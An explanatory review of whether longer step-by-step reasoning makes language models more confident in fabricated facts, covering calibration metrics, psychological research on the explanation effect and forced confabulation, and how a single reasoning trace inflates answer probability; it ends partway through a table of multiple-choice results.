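# Does longer step-by-step reasoning make language models more confident in fabricated facts?

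## What confidence, calibration and longer reasoning mean

Large language models answer questions by generating text, and many now write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. Its effect is less clear when a question asks for a fact the model didn't learn in training, or learned poorly. Models then often state a specific false claim as if it were established, which researchers call a factual hallucination or a fabricated fact. People who explain why a claim might be true tend to believe it more afterward. A model's written reasoning about an unknown fact looks similar, with an early guess followed by sentences that support it.

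Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) report one such case in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research. The prompt told the model to answer only if it was sure. On a low reasoning setting, the model answered "I don't know". On a high setting, it expressed doubts at first but then settled on 2005 instead of the correct year, 1993.

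That example raises three questions. Does reasoning make a model more confident in its wrong answers? Does it produce more wrong answers by turning abstentions (replies such as "I don't know") into guesses? And does any such effect come from the length itself, or does it depend on what the extra text contains?

A model can state more fabricated facts without becoming more confident in them. Zhao and colleagues split the share of questions a model answers wrongly into two factors: the answer rate, which is how often it answers, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, then after longer reasoning answers 60 and gets 40 wrong. The number of fabricated facts has doubled, but the error rate among answers is still two in three, and the model's confidence in each answer may not have changed. Conversely, on a multiple-choice test with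 no option to abstain, a model can become more confident in its wrong answers even though it cannot answer more questions than before.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. For a question $x$, the probability of a whole output, made up of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, is the product of the steps:

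$$p(t_1 \mid x) \times p(t_2 \mid x, t_1) \times \cdots \times p(t_n \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is ordinary model output that comes before the final answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long trace by default, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that reach the right result). The trace $r$ becomes part of the input, so the probability of an answer $a$ changes from $p(a \mid x)$ to $p(a \mid x, r)$. On a closed-book question, which the model must answer without search or documents, it generates everything in $r$ from the same fixed parameters. An invented detail in the trace isn't evidence of anything, but the model still uses it to compute the answer.

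Researchers read confidence off this process in three ways. The most direct is the answer-token probability, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer given all the text before them. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, used it in the simplest setting, where the answer is a single letter. Longer answers are awkward because every extra token shrinks the product. The usual repair, which appears for instance in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is a geometric mean over the $m$ answer tokens, where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th:

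$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.6. Neither number is the chance that the answer is true. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probability of a sequence depends on its length and exact wording, and that many sequences express the same conclusion. For example, probability is split between "1993" and "in 1993" although they are the same answer.

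Stated confidence is simpler to get, because the experimenter just asks the model for it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models choose among ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relied on stated confidence because the companies behind closed reasoning models generally hide the token probabilities. The model generates the stated number as text, just as it generates its answer, so the number need not reflect an internal measure of certainty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $p(c \mid x, r, a)$, where the confidence $c$ comes after the question $x$, the trace $r$ and the answer $a$, and depends on all three.

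Sample agreement is how often a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question many times. It doesn't use the probabilities or the stated number. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), 6 of 10 samples match, so agreement is 0.6. The idea is that an unsure model will vary its answers. But a model can also repeat the same wrong answer, and reasoning seems to make that more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3, an open-weight model that uses the same parameters in both modes. On a set of mathematics problems, two randomly drawn wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in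 all ten comparisons across five test sets and two model sizes.

The readings can also move differently. In the same 8-billion-parameter model, Althoubi found that a higher answer-token probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. So "the model became more confident" means very little unless we know which reading the experimenter took.

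### Scoring confidence against the truth

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. With $C$ for confidence and $Z$ for the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), that is

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

No model achieves this exactly, so researchers measure how far off it is. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence, takes the distance between average accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weights the groups by their size $n_b$:

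$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (c_j - z_j)^2$$

(Another version adds up the squared errors over all the options of a multiple-choice question and can reach 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

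AUROC is about ranking only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Take ten answers, six of them right. Before reasoning, the model has 70% confidence in every one. After reasoning it gives the same ten answers with 90% confidence. Mean confidence minus accuracy, which Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call the overconfidence gap, grows from 10 points to 30. Since all ten answers sit in one confidence group, ECE grows from 0.10 to 0.30 as well. The Brier score before reasoning is

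$$\frac{6 \times 0.3^2 + 4 \times 0.7^2}{10} = 0.25$$

and afterwards it is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.1^2 + 4 \times 0.9^2}{10} = 0.33$$

The total penalty rises because of the four wrong answers. The penalty for each goes from 0.49 to 0.81, an increase of 1.28 across the four, while the penalties for the six right answers fall by only 0.48 combined.

When confidence is the same number $c$ for every answer and accuracy is $p$, the Brier score is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. Here that is 0.24 plus 0.01 before reasoning, and 0.24 plus 0.09 after. The 0.24 comes from not distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so changing confidence by the same amount for every answer can't remove it.

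Uniform shifts are a special case, though. The same ten answers can come out quite differently if reasoning moves the right and wrong ones by different amounts:

| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 1 |
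| 70% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0 |

Giving every answer 60% confidence produces a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust, a weakness of ECE that Wang and colleagues also point out. In the row with 90% confidence on right answers and 70% on wrong ones, ECE is worse than at the start, yet the Brier score has improved and every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A rise in ECE after reasoning therefore doesn't by itself show that confidence has become less informative.

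Comparing confidence on wrong answers before and after reasoning can also mislead, because reasoning corrects some errors and the ones that remain may come from harder questions. Mei and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning level, and Fu and colleagues repeated their analysis on questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Abstentions cause a related problem because all of these scores cover only the answers a model gives. A guess that replaces an "I don't know" is added to the calculation with no earlier confidence to compare it with.

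### Three meanings of "longer"

Studies that report an effect of longer reasoning have made at least three different comparisons.

Some studies compare reasoning with no reasoning. Fu and colleagues asked models either for the answer letter alone or for at least three steps of reasoning and then the letter. Other researchers compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which is weaker evidence because the two usually also differ in training data and training method. Switching reasoning on and off within one model, as Qwen3 allows, avoids this problem. In some studies, the ordinary model reasons too. Yoon and colleagues told both kinds of model to reason step by step, so they compared a long, exploratory trace with a short, tidy one.

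Other studies give the model a larger reasoning budget on the same question. The budget may be an effort level (low, medium, high) or a limit on tokens. If a model offers neither control, experimenters can append the word "Wait" each time it is about to stop, which makes it continue. Zhao and colleagues did this up to twelve times per question. Varying the budget is the cleanest test of *more* reasoning because the experimenter sets the budget and the question stays the same. But a model may not use all the tokens it is allowed, so Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 in the prompt that it must use up its thinking tokens. With a small budget, a model may run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash with 256 tokens could abstain for this reason, which is different from thinking briefly and deciding not to answer.

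A study can appear to show that more reasoning reduces fabricated facts or that it increases them, depending on which of these comparisons it makes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that moving GPT-5 from practically no reasoning to a low level raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and cut its wrong answers from 24.5% to 14.9% of all questions. Raising the effort further, from low to high, increased wrong answers by about 9 percentage points.

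The last kind of study lets the model decide how long to reason and checks whether longer traces go with errors. Braun and colleagues found that the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one, on four test sets that included trivia questions. This comparison is the easiest to run, but it gives the weakest evidence that length does harm, because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. Reasoning models also tend to produce longer traces on problems that take people longer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between human response time and trace length on a set of visual puzzles. These correlations are weak, but they are in the direction one would expect if difficulty increases both.

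The pattern also varies by model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 did best on mathematics problems when its traces were fairly short, solving 93.3%, compared with 44.4% in the longest tenth of its traces. Accuracy fell by only about 27 percentage points for QwQ-32B, which normally writes long traces.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty by comparing traces of the same question. They generated 16 traces for every question, subtracted the question's average length and average accuracy, and correlated what was left. Shorter traces still tended to be more accurate for most of their ten models, on mathematics and science problems. This does not show that length itself causes errors, since a trace may be long because it pursued an approach that failed. The share of abandoned steps predicted errors more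 consistently than length did, and accuracy rose substantially when Feng and colleagues removed the failed branches from wrong traces.

Braun and colleagues varied output length without adding any reasoning. They took 24 short questions such as "What color is snow?", fixed the model's answer, and filled the space before it with up to 20,000 tokens of counting. The model's preferred answer never changed, but several common uncertainty scores fell because they average over every token in the output, and a predictable sequence of numbers lowers the average. A score that averages over the whole trace can therefore show growing certainty when the model has only been counting. A probability taken from the answer tokens alone avoids this dilution.

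## How explaining a claim raises human confidence in it

Psychologists have studied the human side of this question since the 1970s. Their usual method is to have people explain something that may not be true and then ask them how likely it is. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the effect back to an experiment by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz in 1977. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. They then wrote an explanation of why some later event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have occurred in the patient's life. They knew that the event was hypothetical. Those who had explained an event nevertheless thought that the patient was more likely to do it. This rise in belief after explaining why a claim would be true is the explanation effect. (Psychologists usually call it the explanation bias.)

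The participants received no new evidence between reading the case history and making the prediction. That alone doesn't make the change an error, because someone who tries to explain an outcome may notice a detail they had overlooked. Experiments that give opposite outcomes to different groups can provide stronger evidence of error, because if each group moves toward the outcome it was given, at least one has moved for a bad reason.

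In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game (a prestigious postseason match), but the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ.

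The effect extends to people's expectations about themselves. In 1981, Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock asked participants to explain a hypothetical success on an anagram task they had not yet taken, and those participants then considered success more likely. Hirt and Markman cite this experiment as one in which explaining also influenced later behavior, so the expectation may have been partly self-fulfilling. It is therefore weaker evidence of an error than the psychiatric cases, where nothing a participant wrote could affect the patient.

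People can also keep the belief after the evidence for it is discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Some participants wrote an explanation of the relationship. The experimenters then revealed that the case studies were fictitious. Participants who had explained the relationship still tended to believe in it, whichever direction their case studies had suggested. In a later experiment by Anderson, which Hirt and Markman cite, people still had more confidence in such theories a week after explaining them.

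### Why an explained claim seems more likely

Carroll interpreted the election result as a case of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. The habit works reasonably well most of the time, because common things are usually easy to think of. It fails when something comes to mind easily for a reason other than frequency. Someone who has just explained a Carter victory has the arguments for one fresh in memory. When they make a prediction, they think of those arguments first and don't allow for the effect of having just explained them.

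Carroll had some evidence for preferring this account. Earlier researchers had supposed that explaining works by creating causal connections between the known facts and the outcome. But students who both imagined and explained the event ended up no different from students who only imagined it. If the causal connections were responsible, explaining should have added something. (With fewer than a hundred students in each experiment, though, Carroll could easily have missed a modest extra effect.)

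Koehler offered another account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of these experiments. When a participant has to explain why risk-takers make good firefighters, the task picks out one possibility, which Koehler calls the focal hypothesis. To explain it, the participant temporarily assumes it is true and considers how well it accounts for what they know.

According to Koehler, this temporary assumption changes how the participant represents the problem, weighs evidence and searches for more. They work out why risk-taking helps and no longer consider whether it does. A firefighter who ran into a burning building looks brave to them, though the same act could have counted as reckless. They think of daring rescues and forget about injuries caused by haste. When they later rate the claim, it still seems to fit the evidence well, and they haven't tried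 to explain any rival claim in the same way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the omission easy to see. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$ it reads

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

Someone who explains $H$ is in effect estimating $P(E \mid H)$, how well the evidence fits if the hypothesis is true. Calculating the probability of $H$ given the evidence also requires $P(E \mid \neg H)$, how well the evidence fits if the hypothesis is false, and the starting odds. Suppose 2% of patients later contribute to the Peace Corps, and a case history mentions generosity to friends, which is true of 90% of the patients who contribute and 60% of those who don't. The evidence fits the hypothesis very well, but the probability that this patient will contribute is only about 3%. A person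 who judges that probability by the fit alone will be far too confident.

As Hirt and Markman point out, in both accounts explaining makes supporting information more accessible, and people then fail to correct for this. The accounts differ over what it takes to produce the effect. On the availability account, anything that makes the outcome easier to bring to mind should raise its perceived likelihood. Koehler claims that treating a hypothesis as true is sufficient and also changes how people interpret ambiguous evidence. Carroll's result fits either account, because a student who imagines a Carter victory also briefly treats it as true.

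People may become more confident in a claim even without being asked to explain it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) argue that people overestimate the likelihood of an outcome when the question states it. One of their examples asks how likely it is that the price of a barrel of crude oil will exceed $85 if Iran stops supplying it. They suggest that reading the outcome makes people think of the aspects of the condition that would lead to it. If so, even a control group that only reads about an outcome may start with an inflated estimate, and comparing that group with people who explain the outcome will understate the total bias.

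### What people write when they give reasons

Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, examined both the reasons people wrote and the judgments they then made. Participants read pairs of short stories and rated how sound a match they made, from 1 to 5. In one story, an old hawk named Karla gives a hunter some of her feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A good analogy to this story has the same plot with different characters, such as a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbor, which then promises not to attack it. A superficial match also has a bird of prey, a hunter and donated feathers, but the hunter breaks his promise and shoots the bird.

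Participants read a pair of stories, spent three minutes on a task, and then rated how well the stories matched. Some wrote down the reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others wrote what they remembered of the first story or worked on a crossword puzzle. Among 72 students, the average rating was 3.8 after giving reasons and 3.4 after the crossword, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. A second experiment with 128 people found a smaller difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Rating a match is not quite the same as rating confidence in a claim, but "these stories match" works much like a focal hypothesis.

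In the first experiment, the average participant listed about 46 similarities and only 7 differences over the twelve pairs, which is the kind of one-sided search that Koehler described. Participants whose lists contained a larger share of similarities also tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. Participants were wrong in 42% of their claims that two stories shared a deeper plot structure.

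In the second experiment, giving reasons had very different effects on good and bad matches:

| Task before rating | Average rating of true analogies | Average rating of superficial matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Recalling the first story | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Giving reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Participants raised their ratings of superficial analogies but not of good ones. They became more favorable on average and worse at telling good matches from bad, which would correspond to a lower AUROC for a model's confidence. The loss of discrimination was only just statistically significant. The first experiment found a change in the same direction, but it was not significant.

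Participants who spent three minutes on the crossword gave the same average rating, 3.4, as participants who rated the pair straight away, which suggests that the effect of explaining isn't just due to the passing of time. Recalling the first story raised ratings a little, though less reliably than giving reasons. Sieck and colleagues attribute this to rehearsal, since writing something down makes it more active in memory. This increase fits the availability account better than Koehler's, because people can recall a story without assuming that it matches another one.

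Sieck and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Wilson and LaFleur that bears more directly on confidence. Participants analyzed their reasons for acting or not acting in a certain way and predicted whether they would act that way. Their confidence in the prediction rose while its accuracy fell, and both changes increased their overconfidence by the standards used for models.

But giving reasons often helps. Students learn more when they explain worked examples to themselves, and people get better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when they justify each move. Sieck and colleagues propose that writing reasons strengthens whatever a person can put into words. On their account, justification improves judgment when the relevant facts are accessible and easy to express, but otherwise people substitute less relevant facts that they can express. When a person doesn't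 know the answer to a question, the most relevant fact is inaccessible, so the proposal implies that giving reasons would make their judgment worse.

### Invented answers that people later remember

An experimenter supplied the claims that all of these participants worked on. A fabricated fact is different because the person or model that states it also made it up. The closest human parallel comes from research on eyewitnesses, who sometimes face pressure from police interviewers to give answers they don't have.

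*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that Ackil and Zaragoza introduced in 1998. Participants watched a nine-minute film excerpt, and an interviewer then asked them about it. Some questions were about things that had clearly not happened in the film. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other could skip questions they were unsure about. After a delay, participants said whether they remembered seeing each detail in the film or only discussing it in the interview. People who had been forced to invent a detail sometimes remembered seeing it.

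Chrobak and Zaragoza extended this to whole events in 2008. In their film, a camp counselor stands up to make an announcement and falls. The interviewer told some participants that a prank had caused the fall and made them say what the prank was, who did it and how. After one week, participants warned that some questions had no true answer showed no reliable false-memory effect. After eight weeks, participants recalled the invented prank as part of the film with or without the warning, even if they had rejected it after one week.

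*When Forced Fabrications Become Truth* (Chrobak and Zaragoza, 2013) found that participants were especially likely to develop a false memory of something they had invented when it helped explain an outcome they had witnessed. For example, an invented prank would explain why the counselor fell. *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* (Rindal, Chrobak and colleagues, 2017) tested the same idea with false suggestions from the experimenter. People more often reported a suggestion as part of the event when it explained the outcome, but they were less likely to recollect it that way when they also had another explanation for the same outcome. This agrees with Koehler's view that a hypothesis gains belief at the expense of its rivals, although Rindal and colleagues measured memory rather than judged likelihood.

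The usual theory of how an invention turns into a memory is that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. Memories of real events contain more sights, feelings and surroundings, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of thinking. Someone who has to describe an invented prank in detail gives it sights and surroundings. Weeks later, when they have forgotten how the description came about, it resembles something they saw. People whose interviewer told them their invented answer was correct later formed more false memories, and had more confidence in them, than people who heard a neutral "O.K."

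The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants and found an average effect of 0.61 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen participant from the forced group would report more invented details than a randomly chosen control participant about two-thirds of the time. But the results vary so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from large in the opposite direction (−0.84) to very large and positive (2.05).

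Much of the average also comes from studies that compare details within the same person, for example details the person had to invent with false details that are completely new to them. The effect was 1.12 in those studies and 0.32 in studies that compared separate groups, where the confidence interval included zero (−0.06 to 0.70). The question itself can also mislead people, because asking about the logo on a suspect's shirt implies that there was a logo. Part of the apparent effect of inventing an answer may therefore come from hearing the question.

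People who could have said "I don't know" but answered anyway had more false memories than people who had to answer, by 0.36 standard deviations. This seems relevant to a model that could abstain but guesses. However, the comparison excluded the many people who did say "I don't know", and those who remained may have found their answers convincing from the start. Abstentions cause a similar selection problem when researchers measure a model's confidence before and after reasoning.

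The parallel with language models is also limited because the clearest false memories of whole events took weeks to form, while people forgot where the idea had come from. A model's parameters normally don't change while it answers, so this can't happen within a single reply. The role of explanation might still carry over, in that a model would be more likely to keep an invented detail that makes sense of the details around it.

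### When explaining leaves confidence alone or lowers it

Explaining could lead people to a wrong belief by making them rate a hypothesis too highly, or by bringing to mind a hypothesis they would not otherwise have considered. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, distinguished between these possibilities. In their first experiment, 86 students saw which fishing lures caught a fish. Each lure consisted of two stacked shapes, and the ones with a pointy shape at the bottom worked. After each of eight trials, half the students explained the result and half described the lure. All the students then stated the best rule they had found and rated six candidate rules as explanations of the evidence.

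Explaining helped students come up with broad, abstract rules, but it did not affect how they rated the candidates. Koehler holds that explaining also changes how people evaluate evidence, but that account gives little reason to expect inflated ratings here. The students explained observations without being asked to assume that a particular rule was true, and they rated each rule with the results of all eight trials in view and rival rules for comparison. The result does suggest that reasoning could also produce a false answer by supplying a plausible candidate to someone who had none.

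The learning studies that Brockbank and Walker review also had mixed results. In some, explaining made learners less attentive to evidence against a broad generalization, but in others, where the contrary evidence was strong enough, explaining helped them revise their beliefs.

Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, expected people to find an alternative outcome of a study hardest to explain when they had both the actual outcome and an explanation for it, but mostly did not find this bias. Their 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read descriptions of four published studies. Some participants explained a possible outcome without knowing that it was the actual one, some explained it knowing that it was, and others read it with a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained an alternative outcome and rated how difficult that was.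 Among the online workers, difficulty differed reliably between the groups for only two of the four studies, and not in the expected direction. Among the students, it did not differ reliably at all.

This is weak evidence against the explanation effect, because the participants who didn't know the actual outcome had also explained it. The experiment mainly compared knowing an outcome with not knowing it, and every group explained something. Munnich and colleagues also suspect that explaining the alternative removed the bias before they could measure it, which is plausible because researchers use the same exercise to reduce the bias.

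In one well-established case, explaining instead makes people less sure. Most people overestimate how well they understand everyday things such as zippers, an error that psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the standard experiment, people rate their understanding of a device from 1 to 7, then explain how it works in as much detail as they can. When they rate their understanding again, the rating is lower.

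In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that trying to explain one thing led people to report knowing less about others. They had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for both the explained device and the others. That experiment had no control group, and people often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which a control group copied out a text instead of explaining anything. The effect appeared in all three. The drop in confidence can also influence people's opinions. In earlier work by the same group, people who had tried to explain how an economic issue worked moved their opinions further toward those of economists than toward those of the general public. People who had not tried to explain it showed no such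 difference.

Koehler co-wrote that paper, and its finding doesn't contradict his account, because participants in the two kinds of experiment rate different things. People who explain how a zipper works rate their own understanding, and trying to explain it tests that understanding directly. Someone who can't say what the slider does to the teeth discovers the gap on reaching that step. When people explain a patient's future, they rate whether an event will happen. They rarely get stuck, because almost any event has some story that leads up to it, and a finished story seems like a reason to believe the event will happen.

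How hard the explaining feels also affects confidence. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others (2002) about the outcome of a war between British and Gurkha forces. Participants who had to give two thoughts about an alternative outcome considered it more likely, but those who had to give ten considered it less likely. Giving ten thoughts requires searching for obscure ones, and Sanna's group proposed that people take this difficulty as a sign that the outcome is implausible. More explaining therefore doesn't always produce more belief, at least in people, who can notice that they are struggling.

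Explaining tends to raise confidence when a person adopts one claim, can easily find something to say for it and doesn't have to consider a rival claim. It tends to lower confidence when the attempt exposes something the person can't supply. Closed-book questions seem to fit mostly in the first group. Meyers and colleagues note that knowledge of the world's capital cities appears to be immune to the illusion of explanatory depth, perhaps because anyone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether they can. The year John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow is a similar fact. It has no mechanism to trace, so a person could write about it at length without reaching a step they can't explain. Failing to recall the year is the useful warning, and it comes before any explaining starts. Someone who picks 2005 anyway needs only plausible reasons for it, which are easy to find for a date in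 the middle of a long career.

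## How written reasoning raises the probability of the answer that follows

In gpt-oss-20b's trace about John Mylopoulos, Zhao and colleagues found the phrase "maybe in 2005" and, later, "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The model had looked nothing up in between. But once the trace contains the second sentence, 2005 is by far the easiest answer to predict. Answer-token probability measures how well an answer follows from all the text before it, so it rises when that text includes the model's own guess, an effect called answer conditioning.

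### Why a single trace looks nearly certain

A model could write many different traces $r$ for the same question $x$. Its overall probability of ending up with answer $a$ is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang et al., 2025) treats $p(a \mid x)$ as the model's confidence in its answer. The answer-token probability measured after a single trace is instead $p(a \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the trace the model happened to generate.

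The probability a model gives an answer after one reasoning trace can be much higher than the share of its traces that reach that answer. Suppose a model knows little about a question and has three candidate answers. Of its reasoning traces, 40% settle on A, 35% on B and 25% on C. After each trace, the model gives the answer it settled on a probability of 0.99 and splits the other 0.01 between the remaining two.

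| Trace settles on | Share of traces | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 |
| Weighted average | | 0.399 | 0.350 | 0.251 |

This model is 99% confident in its answer on every run, but it answers A only about 40% of the time. If A is correct, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 59 points. If the model never learned the fact and the correct answer is D, it is wrong every time with 99% confidence.

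For any answer fixed in advance, the traces don't raise its probability on average. Traces that settle on A push it up to 0.99 and the rest push it down to 0.005, which averages out to 0.399. The number that goes up is the probability of whichever answer the trace ended on, and we only know which answer that is after seeing the trace. In general,

$$\sum_r p(r \mid x)\, \max_a p(a \mid x, r) \;\geq\; \max_a p(a \mid x)$$

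and the two sides are equal only if the same answer comes out on top after every trace.

Good reasoning also raises the probability of the answer that follows. A model that works out 17 × 24 step by step may be unsure of the product beforehand and nearly certain of 408 afterwards. Almost all its traces end on 408, so the overall probability of 408 is also close to 1, and the probability after a single trace is a good estimate of it. That estimate is misleading when other traces for the same question would have reached different answers.

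(The $p(a \mid x)$ in the formula is not what an experimenter gets by demanding an immediate answer. A model that has to answer at once may favor a different option from the one most of its traces reach. Studies of confidence with and without reasoning usually compare one trace with the immediate answer, and the average over traces doesn't come into it.)

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length. The usual substitute is to sample several traces and count how often each answer appears. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as a way to choose better answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can win the count because many traces support it, even though no single trace is likely.

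The overall probability may not be calibrated either. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated it from 50 samples per question. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on trivia and other factual questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained as assistants were often overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a slim plurality of the samples. So in the invented example, 0.40 is a much better guess at the model's reliability than 0.99, but it could still be far off.

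*Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question before any trace exists from uncertainty about the answer given the trace the model wrote. The second kind is worth caring about because a reader with one trace may reasonably want to know whether its argument is sound. But answer-token probability doesn't measure soundness, because a sound argument and an invented one can make the next words equally predictable.

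Real models can come close to the 99% in the example. Li, Qiang and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and balanced each sample so that half the answers were right, which means a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 50%. Answer-token probability after reasoning had an ECE of 48.4% on school mathematics, 43.7% on harder mathematics and 38.1% on a mixed set of logic, mathematics and commonsense problems. Its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.74, so the small remaining differences in probability still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

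### Immediate and reasoned answers to multiple-choice questions

In a study first posted in January 2025, Fu and colleagues measured the change directly. They ran seven models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, once with their prompt for the letter alone and once with their prompt for reasoning first. With reasoning first, the average probability of the chosen letter rose in all seven models. It rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones.

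Accuracy went up as well, so some of the extra confidence was deserved. The table therefore shows separately the questions where a model chose the same option both ways. In each cell, the first number is for the immediate answer and the second is for the answer after reasoning:

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same option chosen | Brier, all questions | Brier, same option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
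| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
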